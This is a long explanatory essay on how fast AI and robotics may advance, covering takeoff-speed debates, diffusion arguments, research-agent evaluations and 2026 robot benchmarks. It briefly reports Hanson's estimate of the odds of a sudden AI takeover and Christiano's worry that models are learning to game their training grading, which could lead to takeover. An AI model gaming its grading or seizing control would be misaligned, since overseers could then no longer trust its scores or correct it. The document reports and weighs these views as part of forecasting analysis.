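Brooks has little patience with arguments that give a future AI unlimited powers. He compares people who imagine superintelligence to Isaac Newton handed an iPhone, who would not guess that it needed recharging and might well wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. When they answer every objection by saying that the machine will be too clever for the objection to apply, he thinks, nobody can test their claims. In a conversation with Econlib (2018), the host Russ Roberts largely agreed but said these people could still be right. Brooks replied that everything people have ever developed has had limits. That is true, but AI's limits could be far above human ability, in which case most of what people mean by the Singularity could still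 happen.

Brooks's most practical argument is that new technology takes decades to develop and spread. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies such as home electricity and container shipping each needed over fifty years of use at scale to reshape the world economy. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes an idea Brooks had forty years earlier, which took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now important for drones and mobile robots. Factories change especially slowly. Many still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968 to imitate electrical relays, and one large manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades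 every twenty years.

A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of fifty. Brooks answered that people always want to believe their own time is special. This is a reasonable warning, but answering the reader's question requires measurements, and Brooks offered examples he had picked himself.

### Does any of this apply inside a data centre?

Brooks's case is strongest for robots, which have problems that don't affect an AI working to improve AI. Somebody has to build, repair and insure a humanoid, and in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) doubts that current designs will ever use their hands well.

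Brooks's claim that reasoning must rest on a foundation of sensing and moving has fared badly here. If it were true, programs without bodies should have got stuck early, but they have solved problems that no mathematician had solved. A defender of Brooks could say that language models got this foundation indirectly, by learning from text written by people with bodies. That may well be right, but an indirect foundation seems to be enough for research done at a keyboard.

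Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2017 he wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Coding agents have long since become better at this than such a student, and any good chatbot can answer the Frisbee questions.

The warning about performance and competence has held up much better, and it applies directly to AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this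 method a shadow evaluation. It avoids a common problem with testing AI on published research, which is that the answer may already be in the training data.

The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but dropped them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They went through dozens of rounds of AI review without an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats to weak findings. Both stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

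Agents have beaten human experts on tasks with a numerical score to improve, such as training a small model faster. Someone who saw only those results would expect the agents to be brilliant researchers, and Brooks warns against this kind of inference.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own preferred approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so the particular model and tools probably did not cause them. But both models are older than the best ones of December 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that an agent unable to complete a project alone can still speed up the people who can.

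Brooks's time scales hardly apply to AI research itself. He points out in the 2017 essay that web companies change their software almost hourly because installing new code costs next to nothing. A laboratory that finds a better training method can use it in the next experiment, without waiting for anyone to replace a fleet of lorries.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual because people and organisations take time to adapt. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to change the economy as those did, over decades and through the choices of the people who use it. They reject a fast takeoff and think that superintelligence, as people usually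 describe it, is an incoherent idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms take up the tool. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress at one does not remove the limits at the others. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did fairly little for a factory until its owner reorganised the building and the work around electricity.

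Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, complains that people confuse diffusion with deployment. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of users overnight, but they may not do much with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had only about 200 million. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. These figures all predate the coding agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about how adoption works than about its current speed.

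Better AI does not automatically remove the obstacles, because many of them, such as laws, liability, professional rules and habits, lie outside the AI and take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the claim that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A common reply is that drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years. The three agree, but think the analysis should begin there, by asking which parts of testing could go faster, for example through computer simulation or different rules. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticise both people who defend existing institutions for their own sake and people who think superintelligence will sweep those institutions away.

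*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow where safety matters, but objects that the essay uses these points to play down AI's impact. The speed of diffusion depends largely on whether AI remains a tool that organisations adopt. If AI could do nearly every job in a law firm, somebody could start a new firm around it instead of persuading an old one to reorganise. The new firm would still need licences and clients, so some delay would remain, though probably much less.

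### Does slow adoption slow the laboratories?

Slow adoption could hold back AI research if better AI depends on experience of real use. Narayanan claims in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the idea with self-driving cars, whose developers needed field trials to gather the data for the next version. Nobody at Waymo seems to have foreseen that its cars would honk at each other and wake the neighbours when crowded into one car park at night.

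This argument makes sense for cars, robots and medicine, but much less for AI research, where laboratories use the AI they build. A failed experiment or a rejected piece of code becomes data the same day, even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption could also reduce funding for chips, but investors have been paying for chips well ahead of the revenue.

Research has bottlenecks of its own, however. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work a hundred times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

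overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

Speeding up half the work makes the whole job just under twice as fast. Speeding up 90 per cent makes it about nine times as fast, and 99 per cent about fifty times. So the last few tasks that need human judgement matter more than almost everything AI has already taken over. The rule does not predict how long those tasks will keep needing it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress where success is easy to check, as with the efficiency of AI systems, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress in every area. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Narayanan doubts that AI can reach recursive self-improvement, in which it automates its own research, "simply by hill climbing at scale". But he is very open to the possibility that the limits on judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

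They have also begun to pay more attention to AI self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that they rarely discussed it because the important bottlenecks lay outside the technology, and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In November 2026, they and Bommasani announced a new organisation whose research agenda listed measuring progress towards self-improvement first.

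On the whole, slow diffusion is a poor argument against a software intelligence explosion, because an AI company could go through one while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the previous year's product. It is a much better argument against the popular expectation that the world outside the company would change just as fast.

### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, based his argument for slow progress on money and computing power. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work, and a chance of around 30 per cent that this will happen within ten years. Both estimates cover only jobs that a person can do from home, so they leave out work that requires robots.

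He began by asking which trend people are extrapolating when they predict full automation in a few years. Impressiveness is hard to measure, so he chose the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and that NVIDIA's revenue would reach this level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same exponential rate. But such growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the next quarter-century.

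Erdil thought it most plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30 per cent with each doubling. Each doubling would then take about 43 per cent longer than the last. If the first took a year, seven doublings would take 26 years instead of seven. A modest slowdown could therefore turn a forecast of less than a decade into one of several decades. A reader who expects no slowdown has little reason to accept his median forecast.

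His second argument uses Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easier for machines than things a small child does without thinking. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like compiling a research report from the web. The tasks AI still cannot do should be the ones where its advantage is smallest. Long projects that mix text, images and many separate decisions should therefore need a great deal of computing power, at least at first.

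Suppose a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, enough to match four million brains. If computing prices keep falling at the current rate, in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second, roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains. Erdil thought this was a natural time to expect AI's work to become more economically important than human work.

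This calculation is about replacing everyone. Far fewer than four million people do AI research, so by the same estimate the chips of 2024 could already have run an automated research workforce if the programs were good enough. Erdil answers that researchers also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and that their work is too messy for AI to take over much earlier than other remote jobs. He says these arguments are not very strong. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, AI's algorithms would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

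Expert opinion has since moved away from Erdil. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) admits that he had just finished researching why forecasts were getting longer when opinion changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A change of mood proves little by itself, but agents are an area where Erdil expected slow, expensive progress.

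### Gradual, and possibly very fast

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expects AI to advance through many small innovations spread across the economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that academic subjects often come down to a few simple essences but living things and industries do not, and that intelligence should be more like an industry. He reads the research as showing that even human language and culture grew out of several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in its basic design. He would like more research on large, sudden innovations that greatly improved performance.

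In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than 1 per cent. To leap ahead of the world, a single project would need an advance that is sudden, improves a wide range of abilities, and stays secret for a long time. Each is rare, and the combination is rarer still. Reasoning models are a partial counterexample. They brought a fairly sudden improvement across many tasks, but competitors had their own within months. This fits Hanson's view that the industry advances together, but not his expectation that the steps will be small.

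Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, took over the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first. AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and warfare, so the world would be radically changed by the time the more intelligent machine arrived. Brooks made much the same point, joking that people will meet merely grumpy machines, then belligerent ones, before they meet one that wants to destroy humanity.

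Christiano's argument depends on AI being useful roughly in proportion to its ability. The obvious objection is Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear pile, which does almost nothing when it is just short of the critical size. But METR's findings suggest that AI's usefulness has been roughly proportional to its ability so far.

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff in measurable terms, as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

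His definition fits awkwardly with the argument from diffusion. If AI improves smoothly inside laboratories while companies and governments take decades to adopt it, world output might show little effect until AI is far beyond human ability. The takeoff would then count as fast even without a sudden jump. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about adoption, economic growth is a poor warning signal.

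In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by the share of tasks that AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it for them. He estimated how long AI would take to go from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. He expects AI to reach 20 per cent of tasks in AI research before it does in the economy as a whole, so takeoff starts earlier in AI research.

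| Time from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | Chance, all cognitive work | Chance, AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest. The mountain rises continuously, and no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

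A gradual takeoff could still be near, and believing in one does not mean being relaxed about the next few years. Christiano believes in slow takeoff, but Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

### Steady progress may be enough

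Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks the dispute about an intelligence explosion may matter less than people suppose. He points out that AI has improved quickly at mathematics since 2023, yet nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress only continues at its present rate.

Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects. A technology usually does little for a business until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very quickly and soon levels off, as economists have found for electrification and computer-controlled machines. Smith calls these episodes "little local Singularities". They can be reconciled with Brooks's fifty years, because each factory can change quickly while the last factory changes decades after the first. Gradual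 change in the national average would be little help to the workers in any one factory.

Smith includes physical work in his forecast, and thinks that even robotics looks solvable with existing kinds of AI. He says this in passing and gives no evidence. AI's success in mathematics isn't evidence for it either because, as Brooks argued in 2017, a machine's success at one task is a poor guide to what else it can do.

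## What robots can do in 2026

Whether Smith is right about robotics depends on what share of all their attempts robots complete successfully. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They considered only autonomous robots, which excludes most factory robots because those repeat a programmed routine. For each task, they gave one of five grades to the robot that did it best, whether it was a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone.

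| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, but in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
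| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades mostly involve moving from one place to another. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course without doing any harm when it is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass. The exception is warehouse picking, where a company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems like this succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

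The closest any robot had come to assembling furniture was in Berkeley, where one held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. Robots have made omelettes and peanut butter sandwiches, but cooking did not get a better grade because the task, as Rivière and Denain define it, includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, and nobody had tried that. The grades therefore depend partly on how demanding each task is.

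Rivière and Denain identify transfer to new tasks and settings as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have trained for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that it would work elsewhere without a demonstration. A warehouse can tolerate this, but owners would not want to retrain a household robot whenever they bought new bedding. Speed matters less because, although robots usually take three to ten times as long as a person, they can fold the laundry while the owner is at work.

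Later results strengthen two of the grades. For laundry, the survey relied partly on results from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. A newer model from Sunday Robotics, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments without help, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A pilot grade would still need real customers with mixed laundry, and the commercial service in the survey had folded more than 200,000 towels but little else.

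Package sorting has a stronger case for a higher grade. The survey's evidence was a one-hour video from the humanoid maker Figure, in which a robot handled packages with about 95 per cent accuracy. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure's Helix 02 model has run a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours. That would justify a pilot grade if the robot was doing a customer's work. However, Helix 02 depended on training data from the place where it would operate.

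### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested whether its humanoids could do chores in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a robot foundation model first trained on Index, Figure's own dataset of human behaviour. Engineers then made three versions of the model, one for each chore, using examples from other places. The robots had therefore learned to make beds, but had never encountered these beds or rooms. Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which can give the false impression that the robots worked out the chores for themselves.

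The rules were stricter than in most robot tests. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the training examples for the chores. It did not adjust the models between homes. As Infobae describes the scoring, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a minute allowed for each. Each towel's corners had to end up within an inch of one another in at most three minutes. On the bed, the pillows and both top corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, with the cover smooth. Robots got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

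Figure also ran a control. It trained a second set of models with the same design and the same examples of the chores, but without Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
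| Putting away the toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the models without Index, slightly more than its counts support. The control is still strong evidence that the broad training on Index helped a great deal. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index. In another comparison, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 model with half as many examples of the task, even though Figure had tested the older model in the place where it collected the examples.

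The robots are more reliable at each step than their success rates for whole chores suggest. If the chance of success is the same for every toy, a robot that clears away all 14 toys 40 per cent of the time must succeed with each one about 94 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 89 per cent for each towel. But an owner cares about the finished job, and if success at one doesn't affect the others, a robot would complete all three chores in the same home only about one time in six.

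Tony Zhao, who runs the competitor Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to Figure's failures. At Sunday's rate of 99.1 per cent per garment, a robot would succeed with four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time, compared with Figure's 62 per cent for four towels. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two directly, because Figure's robots also had to put the towels in a basket. Nikolai Ensslen, another robot developer, argued that the results prove that learning by imitation does not generalise at all. His conclusion goes too far, because he counts a robot as generalising only if it works every time in a new place. By that standard, a rise from 8 to 56 per cent would not count as generalisation at all.

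The homes may also have been easier than most. The reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes, and toys, towels and bedding are hard to break. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs and hot appliances among the things a household product would have to cope with.

Figure argues that more data will bring further gains. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling made the models better at predicting the next movement, and the largest model's result could be predicted almost exactly from the three smaller ones. This is good reason to expect better predictions from more data, but weaker evidence that robots will get better at chores. Slightly more accurate predictions don't guarantee success at a chore, and Figure did not report how many beds or towels each model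 could manage.

### Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Figure chose its own three chores, but the roboticist Benjie Holson has set tasks for everyone, to draw attention away from dancing robots and towards the ones people want. In September 2025 he published 15 challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each of five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Most of the tasks would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Holson explained in IEEE Spectrum that doors are awkward for robots because the robot has to twist the handle hard, but its grip tends to slip if it pulls outside the arc of the door.

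Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of the tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. It also peeled an orange, but used a tool the rules did not allow. Counting the orange would bring the total to 11, the figure in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

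On average the robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. They took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

These results measure something different from Figure's test in 30 homes. Physical Intelligence trained its robots separately for each task, usually on less than nine hours of data. For the sock, people steered the robot through 176 successful examples. The company did not test whether a robot that could open one lock could open another, but it did show that a foundation model can learn a new skill from little data. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same data, without the foundation model's earlier robot training, failed every task and got only 9 per cent of the way on average.

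Holson had expected all this to take about 15 months longer. He concluded that robotics was moving very fast, and in January 2026 he published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Its 15 tasks include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, putting on a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Robots may take up to ten times as long as a person, which gives them 46 minutes for the duvet cover. Holson says robots are about as dexterous as a three-year-old but have a computer's patience.

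More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. One task is to make a bed, which Figure's robots did in September, but Holson also asks for a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows. Two others, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, overlap with tasks that Rivière and Denain graded poorly. Neither takes a person more than five minutes, and even the longest jobs on the list are far shorter than painting a room.

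Robots have done nearly all the tasks on the first list. Holson noted in January that none had yet peeled the orange without a tool or hung up a man's dress shirt. In April a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock.

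Robots are also learning new tasks from far fewer examples. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Soon afterwards Skild AI announced that its S1 model could complete new tasks lasting up to ten minutes after seeing one video. If these abilities prove reliable across many kinds of task, a household could teach its robot instead of waiting for the manufacturer to do so. But a single example may not cover much variation. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, considers the problem of working against a new background basically solved, at least for his company. He is less sure that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

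### An independent test

Companies choose which of their results to publish, so independent tests are useful. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten robot models on 18 tasks with real robots, including stacking bowls, inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. They used three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each. Every model was trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task and had ten attempts at each task. Three judges scored each attempt without knowing which model was in control.

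The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 23 of its 180 attempts, or 12.8 per cent. The next best completed 7.2 per cent and the worst completed none. Expert human operators controlling the same kinds of arms remotely succeeded every time, so the arms were good enough for the tasks and the failures came from the models.

Success rates varied widely between tasks. On one type of robot, π0.5 stacked the bowls in six of ten attempts and stood up the bottles in five, but it never inserted the charger. On another type, it succeeded in only two of 60 attempts at a different set of tasks. An average success rate across tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot can do a particular job.

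Chen and colleagues also tested 30 models in simulation. The best model completed 8.8 per cent of the tasks overall, while people operating the simulated arms completed 76 per cent. With credit for partial progress, it scored about 22 out of 100 in familiar scenes, but only 1.6 when the researchers changed the objects, lighting, background and clutter. Every model succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on instructions that were not in the training data, even though the data covered the necessary skills.

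These numbers are much worse than Figure's 56 per cent, but the two tests don't contradict each other. Several of the RoboDojo tasks need much more precision than putting toys in a basket, and 100 demonstrations are not many. The results stop at 3 July 2026 and do not cover Helix 2.5 or π0.6, the successor to π0.5 that Physical Intelligence used for Holson's challenges. The test is better evidence about models that outside researchers can train than about the best ones inside companies.

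### Robots at work

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the total had risen 9 per cent in a year and that factories installed over 600,000 new robots. Most industrial robots do one job in one place, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. They need very little intelligence because engineers have removed nearly all the variation from the work.

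Humanoids add very little to this. By September 2026 Figure had built just over 350 of its current model, the Figure 03, and said it could make one an hour. Even at that rate, working day and night, it would make fewer than 9,000 a year.

The best-documented humanoid job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. For ten months in 2025, the older Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped to produce over 30,000 cars. It averaged roughly one part every 50 seconds and worked a little under 30 hours a week, less than a full-time employee. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. But months of real work exposed weaknesses that a short demonstration would have missed. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Figure redesigned the electronics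 in the forearm and wrist as a result, and that 40 Figure 03 robots have since started work at the plant.

When a reporter for Understanding AI visited a pharmaceutical warehouse in China in May 2026, a robot from the company Galbot was taking boxes off the shelves and dropping them into a chute for delivery workers. The robot took around 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour, though Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, which the company said took only five minutes. That is practical in a warehouse with a list of products, but it would be much less practical in a home, where new objects arrive all the time and nobody keeps a list.

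Other companies also choose jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but little enough for a robot to handle. Many humanoid deployments therefore involve moving firm objects, turning packages, packing boxes or folding clothes. Each deployment usually takes a lot of preparation.

Working beside people is harder still. Most legged humanoids have to balance actively, so they fall over if their motors stop. Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from its customers' staff, though it plans to have them work outside the enclosures soon. The G1, a popular and fairly cheap humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down.

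The first humanoid robots for the home will come with human help. 1X is taking orders for NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and plans to start deliveries in the United States in 2026. Market Business News reports that NEO will have basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Owners may find this very useful, but some of the chores NEO finishes will not show what robots can do alone. Families with young children cannot take part in this year's trials.

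### How to read a demonstration

The most famous robot performances of 2026 had little to do with this work. In February, robots from Unitree did backflips and martial arts alongside human performers at China's Spring Festival Gala. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing later in the year, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The fastest robot at the previous games took more than 20 seconds.

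The first question about a robot demonstration is who was in control. At a party in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and, as Elon Musk had promised, walked among the guests, but people were almost certainly controlling them remotely. The demonstration was therefore much better evidence of what the robots' bodies could do than of what their software could do. The Unitree dancers were autonomous in the sense that nobody was steering them.

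Autonomy means much less when nothing unexpected can happen. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up. According to The Decoder, Figure says that engineers plan most of the movements of jumping and dancing robots in advance, and that the performance fails if an object shifts. Figure sells a rival approach and has an interest in this comparison, but it is sensible to check whether a performing robot would notice if somebody moved its stage props by half a metre.

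Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots beat Bolt's record on the first day of the games. Most of the robots in the 100 metres then crashed into a padded wall at the end of the empty track, and one caught fire. In the weightlifting, a robot ran into the judges' table. Brooks's warning against judging machines as if they were people applies here, because a person who could run that fast would also know how to stop.

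Robot hardware has improved very quickly. In April, a robot ran the Beijing half-marathon faster than the human world record. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* reports that its maker, Honor, gave it legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Better cooling could be useful in factories, where overheating is a real problem, but long legs are unlikely to help with household tasks such as laundry.

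Video editing can hide a robot's slowness and its failures. Companies often speed up their videos, so a robot that looks fast may have taken ten times as long as a person. Holson wanted entrants to submit videos at normal speed, but he dropped this requirement for his second list because so few companies were willing. He still insists on videos without cuts. The one-hour recording of Figure's package sorter was likewise valuable because viewers could see the robot struggle and recover.

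An uncut video can still show the best of many attempts. A robot that succeeds half the time has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts. Published tests have a milder version of this problem. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually make fewer than 15 attempts per task and vary only a few conditions, which can inflate the reported performance. Even 15 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 per cent, so a robot with that record could still fail more than once a week in a home that used it every day.

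What counts as success also matters. After the first Humanoid Olympics, some of Holson's readers complained that the cleaning robots had waved the sponge around without cleaning much. His second list therefore includes a large ketchup spill that the robot must clean up without leaving residue on the counter.

How much a robot was trained for a task beforehand is usually the hardest thing to judge from a video. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain inferred from this that it had trained on that particular lock. At a trade show in March 2026, Generalist's robot put a phone into its box and took it out again. Several roboticists called this the most impressive demonstration there, though it looks much less exciting than a backflip. Generalist had prepared it in a few days and had not trained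 the robot in the exhibition hall, where a change of lighting might have caused an older system to fail.

Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at QUT in Australia, was more interested in the robot games' contests in bricklaying, book sorting and picking up beans with tweezers than in the running. One humanoid also played tennis against a person, which is better evidence of control than the sprint because the robot had to respond to shots that nobody could plan for.

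## Why physical skill lags behind reasoning

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use these points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI's help.

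By the end of that summer, nobody had announced a robot that could open a granola bar or hammer in a nail under the rules of Benjie Holson's second list of challenges.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists have long known about this contrast. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes how researchers found this out. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs about as good as a first-year student. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

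Moravec, like Brooks, attributed the gap to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People take these abilities for granted because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they didn't notice until they could compare themselves with computers.

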